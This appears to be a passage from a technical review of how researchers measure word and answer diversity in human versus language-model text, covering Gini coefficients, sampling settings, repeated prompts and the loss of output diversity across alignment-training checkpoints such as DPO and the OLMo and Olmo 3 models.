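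Biswas and colleagues did not report G. If it were 0.90 on reduced counts for every source, converting to plain counts would give 0.78 for the people, 0.84 for Qwen, 0.86 for GPT-OSS and 0.87 for Llama. The higher values for the models would agree in direction with the Chinese study. However, the assumption that G is equal across sources on reduced counts is untested, and these figures can't be compared with those for whole texts because the most frequent words were removed.

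### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | What the researchers counted | Where they counted it | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Characters | Whole collections | People |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Constructions | Whole corpora | People |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Word classes | Whole corpora | Five of six models |
| Kendro and colleagues | Dictionary forms | Each essay | Models |
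| Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii, one prompt | Rare words | Each letter | People |
| Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii, many prompts | Rare words | Each essay | Nearly equal |
| Biswas and colleagues | Words except very common ones | Whole corpora | People |

Whether researchers pool texts before measuring them accounts for some of the disagreement. A model can avoid repeating a word within an essay and still use the same 250 words in every essay. Its writing would then look diverse when researchers measure each essay separately and monotonous when they merge the essays. Guo and colleagues chose a measure for the whole corpus because a moving average can miss words that recur across outputs. The ChatGPT essays and the English poems may therefore differ less than their opposite results suggest. Researchers could check this directly by cutting equal numbers of human and ChatGPT essays to the same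 length, pooling each group separately, and counting the word types in each pool.

The share of rare words is intermediate between the two methods. It is calculated for a single letter, but the words are ranked using a list compiled from many letters. A student's letter about an unusual hobby has a high share, even if it is repetitive, because other writers do not mention that hobby.

The measured difference between human and generated text also depends on the unit counted. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares the frequencies of single words and of longer sequences. The curves for single words look very similar in human and generated text, but the gap widens as the sequences get longer, with human text more varied. A Gini coefficient on single words would miss most of that difference. The least varied text in the comparison is Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, in which every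 sentence occurs twice, so low diversity can also be a human author's deliberate choice.

However, longer sequences do not always widen the gap. In the English poems, the ratio of distinct three-word sequences to total words is 0.94 for both people and GPT-OSS, 0.80 for Llama and 0.98 for Qwen. By this measure, Qwen is slightly more varied than the human poets, although its vocabulary is much smaller. Removing common words probably contributes to this result, because phrases such as "in the light of" can no longer repeat in full.

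Genre affects what a writer can vary. A journalist has to use the names and facts of the story, and the news models received the headline and the first three words, which fixed part of their vocabulary. A Qilv fixes the number of characters but lets the poet choose the images. Any essay on broad knowledge is bound to repeat words such as *knowledge* and *subject*.

Results also depend on the model and its settings. In the essay study, ChatGPT 3.5 used 41.28 types per 50-word stretch, compared with a human average of 38.49. The newer models were further from the human average, with 44.18 for version 4.5 and 44.97 for o4 mini. Mikhaylovskiy found in *Zipf’s and Heaps’ Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* that generated text follows the usual laws of word frequency and vocabulary growth only within a narrow range of temperatures. The best temperature is close to 1 for most base models and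 higher for instruction-tuned models. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different results if one used a temperature of 0.7 and the other used 1.

The human corpora vary at least as much. Zhao and colleagues used poetry that readers have preserved for centuries, Zamaraeva and colleagues used edited journalism, and Kendro and colleagues used essays that paid volunteers wrote for a survey. A model whose output was equally diverse in all three genres could seem less diverse than the poets and more diverse than the volunteers.

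## Experiments that vary settings or repeat the same prompt

Comparing a human corpus with a machine corpus mixes up the effects of the writer, the task and the generation settings. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the task fixed and changing one setting at a time. They can also send the same prompt many times to see whether a model repeats its answers.

### One survey task under 150 combinations of settings

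The largest such experiment on word counts is a marketing study, *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026). It started from a survey of 173 students at a US university about Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Nashville, New Orleans and New York. The students wrote up to four words or phrases they associated with each city. They also completed a reply beginning "Yes, I..." to a friend who had heard they had a great time in the city, and another to a friend who had heard they had a terrible time.

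France and Albinsson gave the same tasks to six models (ChatGPT 3.5, 4.1 and 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1) at five temperatures from 1.0 to 1.8, using five prompts. The basic prompt closely followed the students' instructions. The extended prompt added a request to be creative and consider different aspects of the city. A third also asked for responses "sampled from the full distribution of possible responses", and the last two added 10 or 50 randomly chosen student answers as examples. For every combination of city, task and settings, they collected about 173 responses, pooled them and reduced the words to their stems. They then calculated several indices, but not the Gini coefficient.

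They then fitted a linear regression for each index to estimate the effect of each setting with the others held constant. The table gives the estimated changes. The first row is the published effect of one unit of temperature multiplied by 0.8, and the other rows compare each prompt with the basic one.

| Change in settings | Top-ten share | Entropy (bits) | Yule's K | Simpson concentration | Extra words per response |
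|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 1.0 to 1.8 | −0.059 | +0.71 | −66 | −0.006 | +2.2 |
| Extended prompt | −0.112 | +1.00 | −122 | −0.012 | +18.2 |
| Extended, full distribution | −0.121 | +1.04 | −131 | −0.013 | +12.9 |
| The same with 10 examples | −0.095 | +0.81 | −113 | −0.011 | +1.6 |
| The same with 50 examples | −0.101 | +0.87 | −118 | −0.012 | +2.5 |

The top-ten share is the proportion of running words that belong to the ten most frequent types. The regression predicts a share of 43% for Gemini's negative replies about Las Vegas at a temperature of 1.0 with the basic prompt. The extended prompt lowers the share by about 11 percentage points, almost twice as much as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.8 does. All effects on the four indices are statistically significant at the 0.1% level, and the settings, tasks and cities together explain 56% to 69% of the variation.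 Yule's K and Simpson concentration are nearly the same quantity, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Someone who tested only the basic prompt could therefore mistake its effect for a limit of the model. Part of the improvement could come from length, since the extended prompt nearly doubles the length of a typical reply. But the prompts with student examples achieve most of the gain with replies only about two words longer. If the researchers drew new examples for every request, though, some of that gain could come from the changing prompts, which would produce varied answers even from a model that repeats itself on a fixed prompt.

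### More even counts and fewer rare words

Among the six models, ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 had higher entropy and a lower top-ten share than Gemini, but words that occurred only once made up a smaller share of their text. France and Albinsson concluded that a model can use words more evenly while using fewer rare ones.

That is possible, since text B above is perfectly even and has no rare words, but it is less clear whether it happened here. The averages below come from the regression coefficients, with every combination of settings weighted equally. Evenness is the average entropy divided by the maximum entropy possible for the average number of types.

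| Model | Words per response | Types | Entropy (bits) | Evenness | Share of words that occur once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.8 | 457 | 7.06 | 0.80 | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 46.4 | 656 | 7.19 | 0.77 | 2.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 39.5 | 740 | 7.33 | 0.77 | 2.9% |

By this rough calculation, ChatGPT and Mistral used their words slightly *less* evenly than Gemini did. Their entropy was higher because they used more distinct words. Their smaller share of one-off words may also be an effect of length. Multiplying that share by the words per response gives about 1.1 one-off words per response for all three models, but ChatGPT and Mistral wrote longer responses.

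France and Albinsson did use normalised entropy, which corresponds to the evenness column, to compare the models with the students. They chose a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting for each model, which gave 12 comparisons per task. The students had the highest evenness on both sentence tasks and the second highest on word association, behind Gemini at a temperature of 1.8. Their Simpson concentration was about average. France and Albinsson suggest that the students used a broad vocabulary but shared a few common associations, which weigh heavily in Simpson concentration. The students' answers were also among the shortest, which tends to raise evenness.

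On word association, Gemini at a temperature of 1.8 had the diversity values closest to the students', and the two sets of answers covered many of the same topics. But the match in diversity was partly due to spelling. Much of Gemini's variety came from compound adjectives such as *walletemptying*, *walletdraining* and *gumboscented*, each of which counted as a new type because the program had removed punctuation. The first two express the same complaint about prices, which the students usually made with the single word *expensive*. A word index therefore gives a higher score for rewording the complaint than for repeating one plain word.

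### Sampling settings and word indices

In the tourism experiment, some responses at temperatures of 1.6 and above began normally and then turned into odd symbols or fragments of several languages. France and Albinsson replaced the clearly broken responses and used no temperature above 1.8. Dubois and colleagues show how the indices change when such text is left in.

They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each under 37 settings. For each setting, they measured Simpson concentration, the Zipf exponent (how steeply word frequencies fall) and perplexity, which is very high for nonsense. The G column below, which is not from their paper, applies the general Zipf formula given earlier to a vocabulary of 1,000 types, so it shows the effect of steepness alone.

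| Source or setting | Simpson concentration | Zipf exponent | G for 1,000 types | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.0066 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 14 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0096 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.0073 | 1.19 | 0.85 | 11 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.0057 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 38 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.0022 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 612 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 14,476 |
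| Top-p 0.3 | 0.0101 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.0067 | 1.19 | 0.85 | 19 |
| Repetition penalty 1.3 | 0.0003 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 737 |

Changing the settings can make the same model look more monotonous than people or far more diverse. In this calculation, G falls by 0.12 as the temperature rises from 0.5 to 1.0. That drop is larger than the gap between AI poems and good historical poems in Zhao and colleagues' study, although that study's values are for characters, so the two are not directly comparable.

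The text at a temperature of 1.3 is nonsense but scores as the most diverse, like the random words in the earlier example. Values close to those for human text are a better target than the lowest possible G, and several settings reach them, including top-p 0.95 and top-k 100.

The last row shows that a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred in the text, can affect two indices differently. When Dubois and colleagues raised the penalty from 1.05 to 1.30, Simpson concentration fell from 0.0031 to 0.0003, while the exponent fell only from 1.10 to 1.08. The penalty acts most often on common words such as *the*, which determine most of the Simpson value. The exponent comes from a line fitted through all the ranks, most of which belong to rarer words.

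Temperatures are also hard to compare between models, even when the number is the same. In pretests, France and Albinsson found that OpenAI's models gave almost identical responses at temperatures below 1.0, while Llama-3.2-3B is close to human word statistics at 0.9.

### A Gini index for fine-tuning data

Uneven token counts in the training data could be one reason for uneven counts in the output. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, studied the diversity of supervised fine-tuning data, but looked at how it affects the quality of the resulting model. They collected 117,000 instructions, had one model write all the responses, and selected sets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples with different degrees of diversity. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set, and a judge model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a baseline fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples.

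Among other statistics, they calculated a "Gini index" over the model tokens in each set:

Gini index = 1 − sum of p²

This is the Gini-Simpson index, not the Gini coefficient based on the Lorenz curve. The table shows how strongly this index and entropy each correlate with the judge's scores.

| Examples in set | Gini index, responses | Entropy, responses | Gini index, instructions | Entropy, instructions |
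|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.42 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | −0.50 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| 30,000 | −0.69 | 0.76 | −0.28 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues concluded that flatter token distributions in the responses produce better models. The entropy column is consistent with this, but the Gini column does not fit the printed formula. A flatter distribution has a *higher* Gini-Simpson index, so the correlations should be positive if flatter distributions help. The researchers may have calculated a different quantity, such as the sum of p² or a true Gini coefficient, both of which fall as the distribution flattens. The entropy results are safer to cite until someone recalculates the index from the data.

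Longer responses also correlated with better scores, at 0.73 in the sets of 10,000. Li and colleagues therefore repeated one of their experiments using only responses of about 500 tokens, and more diverse data still gave better models. But when they selected the data by whole words instead of model tokens, there was no longer a clear relationship between diversity and model quality.

These results don't show whether evenly distributed training data prevents mode collapse. The scores measure which answers a judge prefers, so a model could score well by always giving the same excellent answer. Nobody sent the fine-tuned models the same prompt repeatedly to see how much the answers varied.

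### Treating each answer as a type

The Gini coefficient can measure repeated answers if the types are whole answers instead of words. A researcher sends the same prompt many times, counts how often each distinct answer appears, and puts those counts into the usual formula. Suppose four models are each asked "Name a colour" 20 times, and ten colours would be reasonable answers.

| Counts of the answers | Different answers | Observed-type G | G over all ten colours | Effective number, from entropy | Pairs of answers that match |
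|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 100% |
| 17, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 10, 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 47% |
| 2 of each colour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5% |

The observed-type G is useless here because it is 0 both for a model that always answers *blue* and for one that uses all ten colours equally. The fixed-vocabulary G includes the missing colours, so it falls steadily from 0.90 for the first model to 0 for the second. The share of matching pairs, which is Simpson concentration without replacement, gives the same order and does not require a list of the colours a model could have named.

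The second and third models also show why the number of different answers is not enough to measure diversity. The second gives three colours and the third only two, but a user who asks twice is much more likely to get the same colour from the second.

### Brands in repeated recommendations

Researchers have applied this approach to the brands that models recommend. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes a standard procedure for sending identical prompts and measuring how the answers vary, and reanalyses data from five earlier studies by his own group. He is chief executive of a company whose product uses the method. The paper's second version withdraws several results because the first version had used synthetic data in place of the study data, so the remaining results call for some caution.

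One analysis covers five requests for Valentine's gift ideas, which three models each answered ten times. Across the 15 combinations of request and model, the rank correlation between the Gini coefficient and Shannon entropy is −0.99. This mostly reflects the difference between one model that named brands and two that named almost none. In those two models' answers, the program mostly matched parts of ordinary words, with "away" and "ember" accounting for 100 of the 117 matches. The data for ten of the 15 combinations are therefore mostly errors, so the correlation is weak evidence that the two indices are interchangeable.

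The Gini coefficient in this analysis also seems to have been calculated over the number of brands in each of the ten answers, not over how often each brand was named. It ranks the 15 combinations exactly as the coefficient of variation does, which measures how much the number of brands varies from answer to answer. If so, the Gini coefficient would be 0 both for a model that names the same ten brands every time and for one that names ten new brands every time. It would measure how much the lists differ in length, which has little to do with mode collapse.

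Żatuchin calculated a second set of coefficients that do compare brands, using 250 questions about product categories that three models each answered five times. He did this in two ways. The first pools all the mentions and calculates G from each brand's total. The second gives every question the same weight by first calculating a brand's share of the mentions for each question and then averaging:

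adjusted share of a brand = average over questions of (mentions of the brand / all brand mentions)

Suppose brand A gets the only two mentions for one question. For another question, A gets three mentions and brand B gets five. Each brand has five mentions in total, so the pooled G is 0. The adjusted shares are 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, which gives a G of 0.19.

| Model | G on pooled mentions | G on adjusted shares |
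|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.198 | 0.691 |
| OpenAI | 0.312 | 0.679 |
| Perplexity | 0.269 | 0.621 |

Gemini looks the least concentrated by the first method and the most concentrated by the second. Żatuchin attributes this to Gemini naming many brands for each question but favouring the same few across questions. These values are provisional because he did not recalculate them for the corrected version and because the program counted any capitalised phrase that occurred at least 20 times as a brand. They still show that the choice of weighting can change which model looks collapsed, even when both methods count the same things.

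Volume and evenness can also change in different directions. Żatuchin cites a companion study in which prompts framed around women produced fewer brands than those framed around men but distributed them more evenly. Its scores were 0.464 for volume and 1.010 for diversity, where 1 presumably means parity, so "about as evenly" would be a fairer description. A study that reported only G would have missed that the number of brands was about half as large. In the Valentine's data, Gemini instead named more brands per answer for women (12.9) than for men (11.3), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

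### How many times to repeat a prompt

Repeating a prompt ten times is cheap, but it may not be enough. Żatuchin estimates the number of repeats from a pilot study. Let c be the variance between the things being compared (such as different questions) and e the variance between repeated answers to the same one. The reliability of an average over n repeats is then:

reliability = c / (c + e/n)

He calls this coefficient G, but it is unrelated to the Gini coefficient. To reach a reliability of 0.80, n has to be at least 4e/c. For the number of brands named in answer to the 250 category questions, c is 0.414 and e is 0.080 on a logarithmic scale, so one answer to each question is enough. For Gemini's answers to five versions of the gift request, c is only 0.006 and e is 0.082, which gives an estimate of 56 repeats, so uncertain that it has no upper limit. The gift request needs far more repeats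 because its versions barely differ in how many brands they elicit, whereas the category questions differ greatly.

Comparing two prompts takes more repeats than ranking many questions. In Żatuchin's simulations, a standard rank test with five answers per prompt detects a large difference in brand counts only 15% to 19% of the time. The test needs 15 to 25 answers per prompt to detect it 80% of the time.

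These figures are for the number of brands per answer. A study of repeated answers can also miss rare ones. If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, the probability that it is missing from a set of ten answers is 0.95^10, or 60%, compared with 8% for a set of 50. Small sets therefore make a model's range look narrower than it is. The share of matching pairs avoids this bias but is still imprecise in small sets.

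Repeats are needed even at a temperature of 0. Żatuchin reanalysed another group's data on five models that had answered the same benchmark prompts ten times at that temperature. Accuracy varied between runs for every combination of task and model.

### Repetition when many answers would be valid

Identical answers are evidence of mode collapse only if other answers would have been equally good. In Żatuchin's category data, three models fully agreed on 143 of the 250 questions, but this may just be because some markets have an obvious leader.

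Jiang and colleagues, who collected the time metaphors described earlier, avoided this problem by using prompts with many reasonable answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users. They sorted the queries into 6 broad categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. They found that individual models repeated themselves, but the similarity between different models was even more pronounced.

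The range of prompts makes this better evidence than a single question about time, but Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about answers to a shared prompt applies to the whole dataset.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each example. Scores from language models, reward models (which score answers during training) and models used as judges matched human ratings less closely when people's preferences differed. Different people may prefer different good answers, so an automatic judge that reflects one taste could fail to penalize a model for repeating one kind of answer and losing the others.

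### Which unit comes closest to mode collapse

Counting whole answers to one repeated prompt most closely matches the definition of mode collapse, as long as answers with the same content count as the same answer. Exact matching works for very short answers, such as colours, but fails for anything longer because a model can word one metaphor in 50 ways, which exact matching would count as 50 different answers.

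Grouping answers by content introduces its own errors. In the corporate reputation data that Żatuchin reanalysed, about 40% of answer pairs were similar according to at least one of three embedding models but not all three. A person could check the groups, but people would also disagree about whether "time is a river" and "time is a stream" are the same answer.

For longer answers, counting extracted items such as brands, names or plots is a workable compromise. It ignores differences in wording, and a program can find the items if it has a good list of them. A poor list produces wrong matches, as with "away" and "ember". Pooling the items, like pooling words, also hides which answer each one came from.

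Of these units, words are the least direct measure of diversity, since nonsense or newly coined compounds for the same complaints can make word statistics look more diverse. For repeated answers, the share of matching pairs is easier to interpret than any version of G, and it works for open-ended prompts, where nobody can list every possible answer.

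## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

A base model and the assistant built from it have the same architecture and pretraining, so if the assistant's answers to the same prompts vary less, the later training is the likely cause. The study of Chinese poems lacked this comparison.

Some developers also release checkpoints, copies of a model saved after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage the variety disappears. None of the three studies described here calculated a Gini coefficient, so the values of G below are calculated from the studies' formulas and examples.

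### How a small preference becomes a near-certainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, from these choices. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

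If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible compromise between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

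new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small β magnifies differences in reward. If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the difference of about 0.41 becomes about 4.1. Exponentiating this makes A about 58 times as likely as B, with a probability of about 98%. G over the two answers rises from 0 to 0.48, close to its maximum of 0.5.

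Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version of this result without the rewards. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its new probability is proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β). For the 60% case, this gives 0.6^10 / (0.6^10 + 0.4^10), again about 98%. The same formula applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

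Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the probability of the more popular of two answers that were equally likely before training.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

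A's probability before training still matters, but much less than the raters' preference. If A starts at 5% and 60% of raters prefer it, training with β = 0.1 raises its probability to 75%.

The same thing happens with more than two answers, as long as one set of rewards can describe everyone's preferences. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. G over these shares is 0.35. After training with β = 0.1, a model that started with equal probabilities for the four policies would name the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time, giving a G of 0.75, the maximum for four answers.

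They also apply the argument to words, and expect the trained model to choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if a rater hardly cares which one a sentence uses. This is true at β = 0.01, where a 51% preference is enough, but at β = 0.1 the same preference only moves the probability to 60%. If many words gain from slight preferences, the word counts of a large corpus would become more uneven, which G could detect.

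The formula describes the result of perfect training. Developers train for a limited time on a limited set of comparisons, so real models may stay closer to where they started. Raters disagree 37% of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this may be noise. Sharpening is useful when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, because favouring the majority answer corrects them, but it removes valid answers when raters differ in taste or opinion.

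### A preference for typical answers

Raters may also prefer text that seems familiar, regardless of its content. This is called typicality bias, and Khoriaty and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect DPO to reduce diversity. The formula above shows what it would do. Suppose the reward for an answer is its quality plus a constant, c, times the logarithm of its old probability. The optimum is then:

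new probability = (old probability)^(1 + c/β) × exp(quality/β) / Z

Training now raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1, even if all answers are equally good. With c = 0.2, raters would choose an answer twice as typical as another of the same quality only 53% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the exponent is 3. Two equally good answers with old probabilities of 60% and 40% then become 77% and 23% likely, and G over them rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Sampling whole answers from the old model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect.

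One proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt instead of the training. The user asks the model to write several answers in one reply and give a probability for each. Even a model that always gives its most typical reply can then produce varied answers, because the typical reply to such a request is a varied list. In France and Albinsson's experiment, a related request for responses from the full distribution added little to the extended prompt, but this did not test the full method.

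### Changing the penalty

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the way the penalty combines two functions. One part of it rewards the new model for spreading its probability over many answers (entropy), and the other rewards answers that the old model considered likely (cross-entropy). In standard training β controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α, and the optimum becomes:

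new probability = (old probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α) / Z

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary training. In the 60% example with β = 0.1, raising α to 0.2 lowers the popular answer's probability from 98% to 88%. Raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%, the share of raters who prefer that answer.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. A temperature for whole answers keeps the answers in the same order of probability.

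To test their method, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with their method at several values of α. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted each of three measures of diversity against each of three measures of quality. On all nine plots, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried. Its output never became mostly nonsense, even at a whole-answer temperature of 11.

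These results show that changing the penalty changes diversity in the expected direction. They are weaker evidence that the penalty caused the original loss of diversity, because flattening a model's distribution should increase diversity regardless of what narrowed it. Mistral-7B-Instruct had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment starts partway through alignment training.

In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B further with DPO, a preference-training method, and compared the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions before and after. After DPO, these probabilities matched the model's accuracy less well, with too much confidence in the chosen option. This is the sharpening that the formula predicts, measured directly on the probabilities. Word counts from a single set of answers would not show it, because each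 answer is only a letter.

### One hundred stories about a doctor

Slocum and colleagues requested a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, generating 100 stories per method. They found that the DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same relationship to the patient. In both of the DPO stories they print, the doctor is Dr. Amelia and the patient is her father.

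This would barely change indices computed from pooled word counts. Suppose the 100 stories contain about 5,000 running words, and the words other than the doctor's name follow Zipf's law with 690 types. G is 0.723 if every story uses a different name and 0.724 if every doctor is called Amelia, while Simpson concentration rises from 0.0312 to 0.0316. The changes are small because the name is only one word in 50.

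The list of the most frequent words would reveal it immediately, because *Amelia* would rank seventh, among words such as *the* and *her*. Reading the top of a frequency list is therefore a useful check that an index cannot replace.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, the DPO model used more names but also produced many strings that are not words, which would make its vocabulary look richer in word counts.

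### Four checkpoints of OLMo 2

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), an influential early study of this kind, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 outputs per prompt but did not publish them, so other researchers could not apply new measures to the same text.

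Khoriaty and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and released the outputs. They used its four published checkpoints: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They sampled responses of at most 100 model tokens at temperature 1.0. The table gives their diversity score, which is the surprisal of the last of ten responses under a base model, given the other nine, multiplied by a coherence term.

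| Checkpoint | 150 everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39 open-ended prompts (NoveltyBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score falls at every stage, but mostly at the first. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 76% of the total drop on the everyday instructions and 63% on the open-ended prompts. This stage uses no reward, so the penalty in the formula above does not apply to it. The formula can therefore directly explain at most the smaller drop in the later stages.

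When earlier responses don't help predict the last one, the score depends only on how surprising each response is individually and cannot exceed about 0.53. The base model scores 91% of that maximum and the final model scores 53% of it.

A low score can also occur when each response is easy to predict on its own, even if the responses do not resemble each other. If each response had a surprise of 0.4 bits per byte, ten completely unrelated responses would score only about 0.30, roughly the final model's value. Khoriaty and colleagues also plotted how surprise changes as more responses become visible, and every trained checkpoint is below the base model from the second response onwards. This is consistent with the trained models' responses being more alike, but the single score cannot separate similarity between responses from the predictability of each one.

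The trained checkpoints also received each prompt inside a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, while the base model received the prompt alone. Other researchers have found that chat templates reduce diversity by themselves, so the template may account for part of the drop between the base model and the first trained checkpoint. It cannot explain the drop from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, since both checkpoints used it.

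Word counts would probably have shown the loss in this experiment. Khoriaty and colleagues also calculated expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), a measure based on the number of different word sequences in a set of responses. EAD rose and fell with their own score on both sets of prompts. However, it covers sequences of one to five words, so the diversity of single words may have changed less.

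### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, the next generation of the same family, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3 is especially useful because its developers trained one 7-billion-parameter base model along three separate routes.

The Think route produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models. The Instruct route, which produces a model that answers directly, starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both models then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third route, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with six variants for different kinds of task.

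For each of 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure is the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

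| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity but lose it at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, because examples from two similar teacher models cover a narrower range of responses than examples from many sources. The pattern holds for most tasks, but fine-tuning left Instruct with less diversity than Think on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and on WildBench, a set of real user requests.

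The Instruct route also shows that fine-tuning can increase diversity. It started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of that loss. This is evidence against treating alignment training as a single process that always reduces diversity. It doesn't prove that the number of sources caused the recovery, because the two sets of examples also differ in content and format.

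Imitating narrow examples is a different mechanism from the one in the formula. Rios-Sialer judges collapse by whether a model captures its training data. By that standard, a model that faithfully reproduces two teachers' habits has not collapsed on its fine-tuning data, because it has learned that data well. The two mechanisms may still be connected, since if the teachers had gone through preference training themselves, their responses would pass on some of the sharpening.

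The effect of each later stage depends on how much diversity is left. DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points but Think's by only 4, since Think had little left. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity from 0.105 to 0.141 before reinforcement learning cut it to 0.078. DPO therefore reduces diversity on average, but this average is a poor predictor of its effect on a single task.

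The reinforcement learning stage had no penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so the formula does not apply to it. Without the penalty, any mixture of the highest-reward answers is optimal. If a grading program accepts ten solutions as correct, a model that always gives one of them gets the same reward as a model that uses all ten, so this kind of training allows a collapse but does not require one.

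RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, partly because several of its variants changed the model little. These variants solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The later version of the coding variant was an exception. It raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its outputs there were slightly more diverse than the base model's.

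### More varied wording, more similar answers

The Olmo 3 results contain the strongest evidence against using word counts to detect this kind of collapse. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated EAD, which is the number of different word sequences divided by the number expected if every sequence were equally likely. A higher EAD means more varied wording. The table compares EAD with embedding distance for five tasks.

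| Task | Distance, base | Distance, Think | Distance, Instruct | EAD, base | EAD, Think | EAD, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Summaries of forum posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.207 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Summaries of news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
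| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Embedding distance falls on every task. EAD rises on ten of the 15 tasks for both final models, more than tripling for stories, and falls on the other five. Someone who measured only the wording would conclude that training had made the stories far more varied, although the 16 stories for each prompt had become much more alike.

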